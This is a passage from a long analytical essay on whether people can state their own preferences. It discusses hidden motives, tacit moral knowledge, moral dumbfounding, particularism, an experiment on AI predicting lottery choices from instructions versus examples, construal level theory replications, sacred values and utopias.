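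A substantial minority did this repeatedly, but the 51% figure can make the pattern seem more common than it was. Each person had seven chances to show it, and it appeared in only 18% of cases overall. The data could not have revealed implicit generosity, so there is no count of the opposite pattern to compare it with. The researchers also had to infer one of the necessary choices from other answers. Still, in a separate task, people classed as implicitly selfish were more likely to exploit uncertainty about the consequences of their actions, which suggests that the classification captured more than random error.

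### What evolution favours and what a person wants

Hanson's broader claims depend on what counts as a motive. In *Hidden Motives*, a Minds Almost Meeting conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he distinguishes *proximate* motives, which are the plans and feelings in a person's head, from *distal* ones, which are the genetic or cultural pressures that shaped the behaviour. He says *The Elephant in the Brain* is about distal motives. In his view, hypocrisy might be the difference between a person's distal motives and the proximate ones they present to others.

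Callard doesn't think this is hypocrisy. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but many people want sex without wanting children. She says that learning how her desires evolved teaches her nothing about them, because what she wants feels so different from what the evolutionary account describes.

Hanson replies that people present their proximate motives as if these were all that anyone needed to know. Evolution also explains details that would otherwise seem arbitrary, such as why men are especially attracted to younger women who look healthy. And he thinks people can act on such knowledge to some extent. He believes that much medical care does little for health and mainly lets people show they care about one another, so when he is ill, he tries to worry less about whether he sees a doctor today or tomorrow. But he grants that the book has probably not influenced most readers'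 behaviour much.

Callard's argument is stronger when the aim is to find out what somebody wants. A father who insists on another scan for his daughter is afraid that she will die. Evolution may have favoured such fear partly because it shows loyalty, but it doesn't follow that he wants to look loyal. His interest in the scan should depend on whether he believes it will achieve what he wants. If he loses interest when he learns that nobody will know about it, he wanted to be seen to care, whereas losing interest because it can't help her would show that he wanted her to get well. Evolutionary functions don't depend on beliefs in this way. A man who has had a vasectomy still wants sex, even though he knows it won't give him children.

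Experiments that change who is watching, or how much a choice reveals, are therefore better evidence of hidden motives than an evolutionary explanation. They support the view that some people act in more selfish ways than they would openly defend, and that some of them don't fully realise it, which is a narrower claim than Hanson's.

### Taylor on researchers who hide what they want

Jessica Taylor, who used to research how to make AI serve human values, has argued that people who deeply falsify their preferences probably can't build an AI that does so. She uses "preference falsification" more broadly than Kuran does, to include preferences that people hide from themselves because of a threat or social pressure.

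Taylor argues that a goal such as "build an AI that is good for humanity" is an empty phrase until it connects with something that somebody wants. People who pursue it to seem good are serving the wishes of an imagined judge. Researchers need their own values to guide complex research, she says, and people who have suppressed those values have nothing to guide them. So at least one person who plans from their actual values must take part, especially in deciding how to define human values. She adds that these values will be partly selfish, because a person's brain looks after only that person's body, and that people who claim to want only the common good have usually left out some of what they want.

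Taylor thinks preference falsification is very common, but her evidence consists of impressions that have other explanations. She notes that people in different centuries have professed very different values, but values can change without anyone lying. People who say they don't mind which restaurant they go to may be polite or indifferent. Those who say they want something and never pursue it may be weak-willed. She also points to differences between what people say they value and what evolutionary psychology predicts, but Callard's objection applies to that comparison. List experiments usually find modest concealment, though they test single questions, not the lifelong habit of pleasing authority that Taylor has in mind.

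It is also unclear how much falsifying one preference distorts a person's others. One reader asked Taylor whether people who lie about their politics must also be lying when they say they like chocolate. She answered that one falsified preference can distort many others, especially related ones, but might not affect them all. In that case, most people who falsify their preferences still have some genuine ones. Another reader suggested that a researcher might be able to work from those.

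Taylor's claim that good research must be guided by the researcher's own values is too strong as a general rule, but it is more plausible where results can't be tested. A locksmith who cares only about his fee can make an excellent lock, because he can test it by trying to pick it. A doctor who hates running can treat a runner's knee, because the runner will say whether it still hurts. But if nobody can check whether a definition of human values is right, a researcher who wants to seem good may choose one that sounds noble and leaves out status, comfort and sex, and colleagues with the same motive may not object.

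That supports a weaker conclusion than Taylor's. The people who define the target should be candid about the less flattering things people want, but they don't have to base every decision on their own desires. Taylor allows that an organisation might employ both people who falsify their preferences and people who don't, provided everyone could tell which were which. The organisation would need a way to find out, and people who had deceived themselves would sincerely put themselves in the wrong group.

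## Is the preference real but hard to put into words?

The woman might have a definite preference and nothing to hide, and still be unable to describe it. English speakers have the same difficulty with the order of adjectives. They say "a big red balloon", never "a red big balloon", and would get "a tiny green suitcase" right even if they had never said it before. Few of them could state the rule, which is that size comes before colour, although they have followed it since childhood.

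The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle, where a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the tightness of the curve varies inversely with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the curve has to be four times as tight. Cyclists manage this without knowing the formula, and learning it would not help a beginner stay up.

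A regular pattern isn't always knowledge, though. The shoppers in the stocking study tended to take the right-hand pair, but none of them would have thought it a mistake to take the left-hand one. But a speaker who says "a red big balloon" hears the slip and corrects it, and when a linguist tells her the rule, she can check it against phrases she is sure of and agree. If the woman's preference is tacit like the speaker's knowledge of word order, a flat that breaks her pattern should feel wrong to her, and she should recognise a correct description of the pattern when someone else gives it.

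### Two levers, a push and a failure to act

Moral judgement is a good place to look for tacit rules, because researchers can write pairs of stories that differ in only one respect. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used such pairs to compare the principles people apply with the ones they can state.

In four of the stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and one man may die instead. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man from a footbridge so that his body slows the boxcar. Each of the other three stories differs from Evan's in only one way. Frank touches the victim, pushing him off the bridge. Jeff lets the harm happen instead of causing it: he sees that the man is about to drop and doesn't pull the lever that would prevent it. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track, but the lever also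 happens to drop a man in front of it there, so the man's fall is a side effect of saving the five and not the means of saving them.

On a website, 332 people rated each character's conduct from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). On average, they rated Frank 1.07 points worse than Evan, and Evan 0.7 points worse than Jeff and 0.5 points worse than Dennis. Across 18 pairs of stories, people judged action worse than omission, contact worse than no contact, and harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. The difference was statistically clear in all but one pair.

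The researchers then chose pairs that a person had rated in line with one of these principles and asked that person to explain the difference. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named any difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The figures overlap because one answer could fall into several categories.

| How people explained their ratings | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
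|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave one that did not fit their ratings | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Were unsure how to explain them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Added facts to the story or claimed to have made a mistake | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could say that acting is worse than failing to act. Fewer than a third could explain why they treated Evan and Dennis differently, and some insisted there was no difference even while looking at their own ratings. When physical contact had influenced their judgments, people could often say so but did not want to defend it as a reason. One wrote that the view was "hard to justify now".

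A sufficient explanation doesn't prove that someone used the principle consciously, because they could have worked it out by comparing the two stories on the screen. Failures to explain are more informative, but chance may have produced some of them. In three of the six pairs that tested means against side effects, the average difference was less than 0.3 points, and individual ratings varied far more than that. Some of the people asked to explain a difference had probably rated one story higher by accident and had no principle to report. Cushman and colleagues found that the contrast between the principles remained after they allowed for the size of the differences in ratings, so accidents are unlikely to explain the whole contrast. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested the side-effect principle with a larger set of people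 and again found that people's explanations often failed to account for their judgements.

It is less clear that the unspoken rule is a moral one. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the same two distinctions, between acting and omitting and between means and side effects, also change how people see non-moral events, and they present evidence that the moral pattern comes from this more general effect. If so, people may hold only the familiar belief that it is wrong to harm someone on purpose, and Evan's act may look more deliberate to them than Dennis's. An observer who listed "harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect" among their values would then have described their judgements correctly but misidentified what they care about.

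### Julie and Mark

In a more famous example from 2000, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people said at once that it was wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. Many ended up saying they just knew it was wrong. The share who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose only from 20% to 32%. Haidt called holding on to a moral judgement without being able to give a reason for it *moral dumbfounding*. He took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people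 look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people had reasons all along. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for the relationship escaping harm and 20 for there being no bad consequences for anyone.

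Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the counterarguments, and none of them changed their mind. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But all 21 also said they could not believe that the siblings' act would have no bad consequences. Many had begun with reasons that the counterarguments did not answer, such as that the act *could* have harmed the siblings, just as people can condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to do so or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was possible. In a third study with stricter criteria, Royzman and colleagues counted only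 one of 53 people as dumbfounded.

The criteria may have been too strict. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues give the example of Pat, who doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat has endorsed a reason that played no part in his decision. Someone who agrees, when asked, that incest might harm the siblings may be doing the same.

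McHugh and colleagues gave the story to 110 people, and 20 of them chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Following Royzman's method, the researchers excluded everyone who had endorsed a reason based on harm or on breaking a moral norm. That left 14 people, none of whom was dumbfounded. But the method also excluded 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did. These 12 had endorsed a reason to condemn the act but had not condemned it, so endorsing a reason is poor evidence that it guides someone's judgement. When McHugh and colleagues excluded only those who had also given the reason in their own words, 52 people remained, and 8 of them were dumbfounded.

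Other estimates are similar. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found that 16 to 20% of people admitted to having no reason in the two studies that offered this answer. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that for almost two decades the evidence had come from Haidt's single unpublished study of 30 people. It found dumbfounded answers in Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern samples too. So the effect seems to be real, but most people who condemn the siblings can say why.

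Dumbfounding is also weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than it seems. As Cushman and colleagues observe, Haidt asked why it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex, but never showed that people's judgements followed any principle more complicated than "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex". Everyone who condemned Julie and Mark could state that principle, though some couldn't give a further reason for it. Reasons have to stop somewhere. A man who likes coffee for its taste may have no further reason, and nobody would conclude that he has hidden knowledge about coffee. The woman looking for a flat is more like the people who rated Evan and Dennis. She can't even tell the agent "I like small central flats", which would describe her choices without justifying them.

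In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh's group proposes that dumbfounding arises from how people learn that a taboo act is wrong. On this account, they see others treat it as wrong, perhaps with a look of disgust and a change of subject, but never learn the reasons because nobody discusses it. People could also acquire tastes without learning to explain them, if nobody ever asks them to. The woman may have learned which streets she likes by walking down them, and may have had no reason to talk about it until an agent asked.

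### Could there be no rule to find?

English has a rule about adjectives that most speakers can't state. The philosopher John McDowell argued that some patterns of good judgement don't follow a rule, so even a perfectly articulate person could not write one down.

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) starts from a kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it because she sees that it does. He compares this ability to see what a situation calls for to perception. The kind person need not have the concept of kindness. She may think of her action only as "the thing to do", even though an observer would call it kind.

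A kind person can't work out what to do just by applying a simple principle to the facts in front of her. If she were always gentle with people's feelings, she would go wrong when sparing one person's feelings meant ignoring another person's rights. To be reliably kind, she must notice when fairness, courage, honesty or something else at stake matters more. McDowell thinks that anyone who tried to reduce a moral outlook to rules, however subtle, would eventually meet cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen even if the person's views hadn't changed since writing the rules, because the rules had never fully captured those views.

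McDowell's view implies that she could be consistent without being guided by a rule that someone could state. He considers it a prejudice to think that only such a rule could settle what counts as treating new cases in the same way as old ones. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a man who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and carries on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and sees nothing wrong. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted our understanding of the rule, and so did his saying that he was adding 2 each time, so stating a rule doesn't guarantee that someone will go on as we expect. Economists have a similar problem when they try to recover a utility function from purchases, since any finite number of choices fits more than one.

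*Moral particularism*, a view associated above all with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, offers a reason to expect exceptions to any rule. It holds that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with colour. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I think a drug is making blue things look red to me and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the aim is to protest against an intrusive law.

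If preferences work like this, the weighted sum that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes is the wrong kind of formula, because it gives each feature the same weight everywhere. The woman might like noise from a café and hate noise from a motorway. An economist could treat these as two features with separate weights. But the woman might like café noise only at weekends, or only on streets where she knows somebody. The economist would then have to split the features again, and a particularist expects the splitting never to end.

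Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in a 2000 essay, *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which starts from the way descriptive facts change moral judgements. We think someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change back when we learn that many more people died as a result. The essay argues that people learn to make such judgements from a limited number of examples and can then judge new cases. If wrong acts had nothing in common that could be described without words like "wrong", learners would have nothing to pick up from the examples and would agree about new cases only by luck. The essay concludes that there must be a pattern in the facts, and that a pattern can in principle be described.

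A particularist can answer that people learn some things from examples without extracting a common element. The encyclopedia entry gives the word "and" as an example. A person who knew only that it joins two true statements would not understand "two and two make four" or "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers know a range of uses for "and", and they understand new ones without comparing them to a central use. An experienced moral judge might similarly know many ways in which cruelty can matter.

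Jackson, Pettit and Smith have the stronger argument about whether a pattern exists, since people couldn't learn from examples that shared nothing relevant. But a pattern can have a description that no person could say or use. Software can recognise a face from a photograph by using a long list of numbers, but nobody could turn that list into a sentence that would help a stranger pick out the face at a station. McDowell could accept that some enormous description of a kind person's judgements exists and still deny that she could write it down as a set of principles. Rough descriptions can still be useful even if his argument is right. Aristotle, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls the forefather of particularism, thought that moral generalisations hold "for the most part". A description of the woman's taste that was right nine times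 out of ten would be good enough for a letting agent.

If people's choices follow richer patterns than they describe, an outsider should learn more from examples of those choices than from what people say about them. An agent who had only the woman's ten choices should then find her a better flat than one who had only her instructions.

### Thirteen lotteries and a written instruction

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran an experiment of this kind, using lotteries instead of flats and an AI instead of the agent. They were interested in AI systems that act for people. Such a system might be told to buy the cheapest flight and book one with a very long layover, which the traveller hadn't thought to rule out.

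The participants were adults in the United States, recruited online. Each person first chose between two lotteries in 13 pairs, and could see each lottery's average payment, variability, and best and worst outcomes. They then had at least a minute to write an instruction telling an AI how to choose for them, and could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote. Next, they decided whether they would rather have the AI work from their choices or from their instruction. Finally, they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs that resembled the first set. Their bonus depended on one decision drawn at random from their own new choices or the AI's, so a poor instruction could cost them money. Six people were excluded because their instructions contained nothing useful, and 23 because they had pasted in text, which left 267.

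The AI was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Ellis and Huang measured how many of each person's new choices it predicted correctly when it had different information about the person.

| What the prediction relied on | Share of new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of their easy choices | 68% |
| Their written instruction | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from their 13 choices | 73% |
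| Their 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to their 13 choices | 75% |

The choices were a better guide than the instruction, by more than chance would explain. Just two choices were as good a guide as the instruction if they came from the harder questions or from a set designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. Claude's descriptions did nearly as well as the choices themselves. So what Claude found in the choices could be put into words, although the people who made them had mostly not managed to do so.

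People were also poor judges of which method suited them. The choices worked better for 46% of people, the instruction for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Among people for whom one method was better, 56% had picked that one, which is not clearly different from guessing. Those who picked the instruction expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. The results were much the same when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

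### How much was hard to say?

The difference between 71% and 74% is about four tenths of a question out of 13. The AI could predict 65% of choices without knowing anything about the person, partly because some questions had an obvious answer. The instruction raised that by six percentage points and the choices raised it by nine, so a few lines of text improved the predictions about two thirds as much as the choices did.

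People might have conveyed more if they had written more. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546, over six times as many. Someone earning about $12 for half an hour's work may stop after two sentences because that seems enough. Ellis and Huang attribute the gap in performance to the difficulty of expressing preferences, and found it was smaller for people whose instructions were closer in meaning to Claude's. But that similarity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gap. Access to the choices and ample effort were not enough either, because descriptions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own. To separate effort from ability, researchers could pay some participants to spend 20 minutes on the instruction, or have an interviewer ask them follow-up questions.

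What people failed to say may also have been quite simple. The economic model that reached 75% describes a person's taste for risk with a single number, ρ, along with another for how erratically they choose. In its usual form, a prize of *x* dollars has the value

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ),

and a lottery is worth the average of these values, weighted by their chances. Take a coin toss that pays $20 or nothing. Someone with a ρ of 0 cares only about the average payment and would swap the toss for a sure $10. Someone with a ρ of 0.5 would swap it for a sure $5. Most people have never thought about risk in these terms, and the instruction "play it safe unless the prize is much bigger" leaves both numbers open. This supports the third explanation in a modest form, since people seem to have lacked the vocabulary for something that an economist can state in a line. It is a long way from McDowell's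 kind person, whose judgement no formula captures.

Better evidence for that explanation comes from people whose choices don't fit any single value of ρ. For example, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the standard theory the person should choose the same prize both times. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to violations of this kind in 1953. Ellis and Huang counted between zero and four of them per person. For people with none, the AI was about equally accurate with the choices and with the instruction. With each additional violation, its accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points when it had the instruction and by 2.6 when it had the choices.

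Random answers would also produce violations, but they should have made both kinds of prediction worse and narrowed the gap between them. Instead, the gap widened in favor of predictions based on choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which take more words to explain but still show up in their choices. The effect is small, but it is what one would expect if the instructions left out part of a real preference.

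The remaining quarter of choices is harder to interpret because it could reflect tacit preferences too subtle for Claude or the economic model to detect, or it could be noise. Given the choices, Claude predicted 99% of answers to easy questions but only 69% of answers to hard ones. Four of the five hard questions in the first set came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, in which many students changed their answers when the same hard question came up again. Suppose a woman randomly picks the first of two nearly equal lotteries 70% of the time. An observer who knew everything about her could predict her choice only 70% of the time, and if she were asked twice, she would give the same answer both times only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So 69% may be close to the best that any predictor could do. In that case, the unpredicted choices would fit the first explanation, that there is no definite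 preference to find, at least for lotteries that are almost equally good.

Ellis and Huang could not check how often people give the same answer when a question is repeated, because they changed every question at least slightly between the two sets. If people repeated their answers much more often than the AI predicted them correctly, both the AI's predictions and the economic model would still be missing something about their preferences. There would be little more to find if people repeated their answers no more often than the AI predicted them.

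Lotteries are also a special case because a few numbers describe each one completely, and the person and the AI both see all of them. Flats have smells, neighbours and a feeling on the stairs, which the woman notices but no list of features includes. An agent might learn much more from her choices than from her words, but still less than the AI learned from lottery choices, because he can't see everything she was responding to. Nobody in the experiment had to say what they wanted money for, either, and people find that kind of question hard to answer about comfort and belonging.

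A more direct test would be whether people recognise their own patterns. Ellis and Huang did not show participants Claude's descriptions of them. They could have mixed each person's description with other people's and asked the person to pick out their own. Including other people's descriptions is essential, because participants in the choice blindness experiments often accepted and defended an answer they never gave. Some elicitation methods already draft principles from a person's choices for the person to correct. The letting agent could do the same on paper, but he would first have to arrange viewings in which size, noise and location vary independently.

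## Why is the general question harder than the particular one?

Someone who can quickly choose between two dinners may have no idea whether freedom matters more to them than comfort. A missing ranking, an unwelcome motive or a lack of words could explain this, but any of these could also make it hard to choose or explain a dinner, so none of them explains why broader questions should be harder. Hanson proposed a reason in October 2022, using a psychological theory about how people think of distant things.

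### Dots on the horizon

According to *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope introduced in 1998, people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. The distance can be in time or space, but a stranger also counts as more distant than a friend, and an unlikely event as more distant than a likely one. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and a couple celebrating their love. The day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

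Hanson's post, reprinted in *Our Thinking*, applies the theory to values. His argument goes like this:

1. Things are harder to compare when they are far away. Anyone can tell which of two cups on a table is bigger, but not which of two dots on the horizon is. Hanson thinks the same is true of things that are distant in time, socially distant or hypothetical.
2. People think of their general, lasting values as far away, and of the local considerations that limit their plans as near.
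3. They therefore find it hard to say which of two general values they care about more.
4. They could still learn the answer from concrete choices in which the values conflicted, much as a sailor who has seen a ship in harbour knows its size when it is a dot at sea.
5. They often fail to learn it because they treat some values as *sacred*. They look at these from afar even when a case is right in front of them.

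Hanson's example is love. Most people have felt lust, infatuation and attachment many times, so they should have plenty of evidence about what love is and how much they value it compared with other things. He thinks they can't use this evidence because they treat love as sacred.

He had argued in August 2022 that people do this because sharing a sacred value unites a group, so its members want to show one another that they see it in the same way. Members see most of each other's choices from a distance. If they also look at their own choices from a distance, they will see them as the others do, even if this leads to worse choices.

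### Tomorrow or next year

In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the more abstract description more often, by 0.92 standard deviations. Hundreds of experiments on the theory followed, and a 2015 review found a medium-sized effect overall.

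But most of the experiments were small, and small experiments mislead when journals mainly publish the successful ones. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) corrected for this, found no credible evidence for the theory, and predicted that a planned large replication would find none either. Calderon and colleagues ran that replication in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number supports the theory.

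| What the researchers varied | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time: tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place: near the participant's city or far from it | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Person: someone similar or dissimilar | No suitable original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood: a 95% or a 5% chance | No suitable original | 0.03 |

On average, people who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. An experiment would need about 4,900 people to detect a difference this small reliably, and the median earlier experiment had 70. The result for similar and dissimilar people was the opposite of the prediction because the abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer, and participants chose nicer descriptions for people like themselves. When the researchers controlled for this, the effect disappeared.

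*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, blames the failure on inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing instructions. Its reanalysis and new study both show an effect of time. Some of these explanations fit the data poorly. Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effects varied by country or language, and excluding the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check barely changed the size of the effects. For SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), researchers also repeated 20 randomly sampled published studies of the theory with two and a half times as many participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

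Distance in time may make people think slightly more abstractly, but there is little sign of the broad effect that made the theory famous. The replication doesn't directly refute Hanson, because it tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, and he needs something closer to the reverse, that people place abstract values far away. But he took that claim from the same theory, and much of the evidence for the theory no longer stands.

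### Does distance blur comparisons?

Hanson also assumes that differences are harder to judge from far away. *Distance From a Distance* (Maglio, Trope and Liberman, 2013) reports nine studies in support of a similar idea. In one, 49 students at New York University read about an organisation that elected its head every two years, and rated how long the two years felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The two years felt longer when the organisation belonged to their own university (an average of 3.96) than when it belonged to Columbia, across town (3.33).

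Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, could not reproduce such effects. In two experiments, he asked 239 students in the Dutch city of Tilburg to guess the fare for a 2.2-kilometre taxi ride. If a distance seems shorter when it is farther away, the students should have guessed a lower fare for a ride in Groningen, 270 kilometres away, than for one in Tilburg. They guessed slightly higher fares for Groningen both times, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

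One version of the effect is well established. Many people would take $5 now over $10 tomorrow, but would rather have $10 in 366 days than $5 in 365. A day's delay matters less to them when it is a year away. But that makes the choice easier, because they can ignore the delay and take the larger sum. Thomas and Tsai likewise report in *Psychological Distance and Subjective Experience* that distancing reduces the feeling of difficulty. In his 2008 summary of the theory, Hanson listed confident predictions and polarised evaluations among the features of thinking about distant things. The theory therefore seems to predict that people will have quick, firm answers about freedom and comfort, but Hanson is trying to explain why they don't.

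He could reply that people are firm about each value separately. They are sure that freedom is very important and that comfort is too, but calling both "very important" doesn't rank them. This is plausible, but the fact that people usually praise values one at a time is enough to explain it without a theory of distance.

### Johnny's operation

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied how people react when someone puts a price on a sacred value. He defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. Exchanging a sacred value for money is a *taboo trade-off*, and giving up one sacred value for another is a *tragic trade-off*.

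In an experiment Tetlock and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to pay for a liver transplant for a boy called Johnny or save the hospital a million dollars. Readers condemned him for choosing the money. They also thought less of him if he chose Johnny after thinking about it for a long time. When he had to choose between Johnny and another sick child, they thought more of him if he took a long time to decide.

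This supports Hanson's claim that people police one another's attitudes to sacred things. If people expect others to condemn them for even weighing a life against money, they have a reason not to learn their own rate of exchange. Hospitals, drivers and parents still have to trade safety for money, and Tetlock found that people tolerate such trades better when someone describes them in other terms. For example, a hospital can describe a million dollars saved on one operation as money for other patients, which turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one.

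But the readers in the experiment ranked Johnny's life above the money immediately, and expected the administrator to do the same, so the experiment doesn't show people who are unable to rank two values. If freedom is sacred and comfort is not, people should find "freedom or comfort?" an easy question and answer "freedom", whatever they go on to choose. Sacredness better explains why they can't say how much freedom they would give up, or which of two sacred values comes first. It doesn't explain the difficulty with space and quiet, which hardly anyone holds sacred.

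People also learn so little from concrete choices because the general values involved are at least as hard to separate as the features of the woman's ten flats. A man who turns down a job abroad to stay with his girlfriend may learn that he wanted to stay, but he also kept his friends, his language and his flat. To find out what love was worth to him, he would need many such choices, with love and money varying separately, and most people get only a few. The participants who chose between a hundred pairs of homes had that kind of variety, and on average they reported their weights well.

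### How much of each?

Another possible explanation is that people have no answer to the general question because it has none. "Freedom or comfort?" doesn't specify how much of each, so on this account people are right not to answer.

Suppose someone has *F* units of freedom and *C* units of comfort, and the value of their life to them is

value = √*F* + √*C*.

This formula scores every combination, so anyone who follows it has a complete and definite ranking. Suppose two men both follow it. One is in a comfortable prison, with 1 unit of freedom and 9 of comfort, and the other sleeps rough, with 9 units of freedom and 1 of comfort.

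| | Value of one more unit of freedom | Value of one more unit of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoner | √2 − √1 = 0.41 | √10 − √9 = 0.16 |
| The man sleeping rough | √10 − √9 = 0.16 | √2 − √1 = 0.41 |

The prisoner would give up some comfort for freedom, and the other man would do the opposite, although they have exactly the same preferences. If someone asked either of them which value mattered more in general, he could only say that it depended on how much of each he had. He would also need to know what counts as a unit, because nobody has a natural way of setting an hour's liberty against a softer bed. Two dinners on a table raise neither problem, since the amounts are already fixed. (A particularist would add that even the amounts are not enough.)

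The survey by Benjamin and colleagues fits this rival account, since people could compare very broad goods once they knew the amounts. The account can also explain why there is no general answer, but not why people expect to have one when nobody gives them amounts. If they understood what was wrong with the question, they would say so or ask "how much of each?" Many of them rank the values anyway, as respondents did in Hanson's polls, or feel that they ought to know the answer and don't.

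### A week in paradise

Detailed utopias are a useful test because they specify how much freedom, comfort, work and company everyone would have. If missing details were the only obstacle, people should be able to say whether they want to live there and, with some effort, describe a world they would want.

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Utopia*, Hanson and Callard discuss the philosopher William James's visit to a planned community near Chautauqua, New York. It had lectures, athletics and soda fountains, and no poverty, crime or police. James went for a day and enjoyed it so much that he stayed for a week. When he left, he was surprised to feel enormous relief.

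Hanson sees a hidden motive in this. People usually blame their unhappiness on not getting what they say they want, so they discover they were wrong only when they get it, which is rare. Callard objects that James hid nothing, because he said openly that he missed struggle. She doubts that the planners could have satisfied him even after he told them. Throwing everyone into a pit for an hour a day would have felt fake, and so would making people queue to go boating, once they knew that someone had invented the queue for their benefit.

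If Callard is right, James cared about how things came about as well as what there was, so he could not have predicted his reaction from any list of the community's features. He learned what he wanted by reacting to the place, as people with tacit knowledge usually do. But one man's relief is weak evidence, and as Hanson says, people often enjoy a holiday somewhere they wouldn't want to live.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports asking several hundred people to rate descriptions of utopias, some from books and some his own. None averaged as much as 4 out of 5. The highest-rated one gave little detail about daily life. People in it could do whatever they liked as long as they left others alone, and could afford whatever they wanted.

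Karnofsky thinks utopias sound unappealing because of how they are described. They sound dull because they have no conflict, uniform because a writer can picture only a few ways of living, and alien because readers value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name. An abstract description avoids this by letting readers assume they will keep what they like, but then they can't picture the utopia. His best-scoring description also includes everyone feeling happy and fulfilled and having strong friendships. Readers who approve of that have agreed that a good life would be good, which doesn't tell us what they want in one. Hanson made a similar point in 2010, when he noticed that almost any simple description of what he wanted for his descendants sounded crazy, apart from hoping they would get what they wanted.

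The survey doesn't show that individuals are confused about what they want. If half the respondents loved a utopia and half hated it, its average score would be 3, even though each of them knew what they wanted. A score below 4 also doesn't necessarily mean dislike. Hanson suspects that even our own world would repel us if described abstractly. It would help to test this by asking people to rate an accurate description of their own town with the name removed. A low score would suggest that he and Karnofsky are right to blame the description.

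Callard's example of mourning suggests that familiarity also matters. She says people typically grieve for about three months after losing someone close. A world in which they recovered the next day sounds terrible, but so does one in which they grieved for 30 years. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the usual length were also the best one. More likely, people have no independent view of how long grief should last and take the usual length as correct, much as the business students took a starting price from their Social Security numbers.

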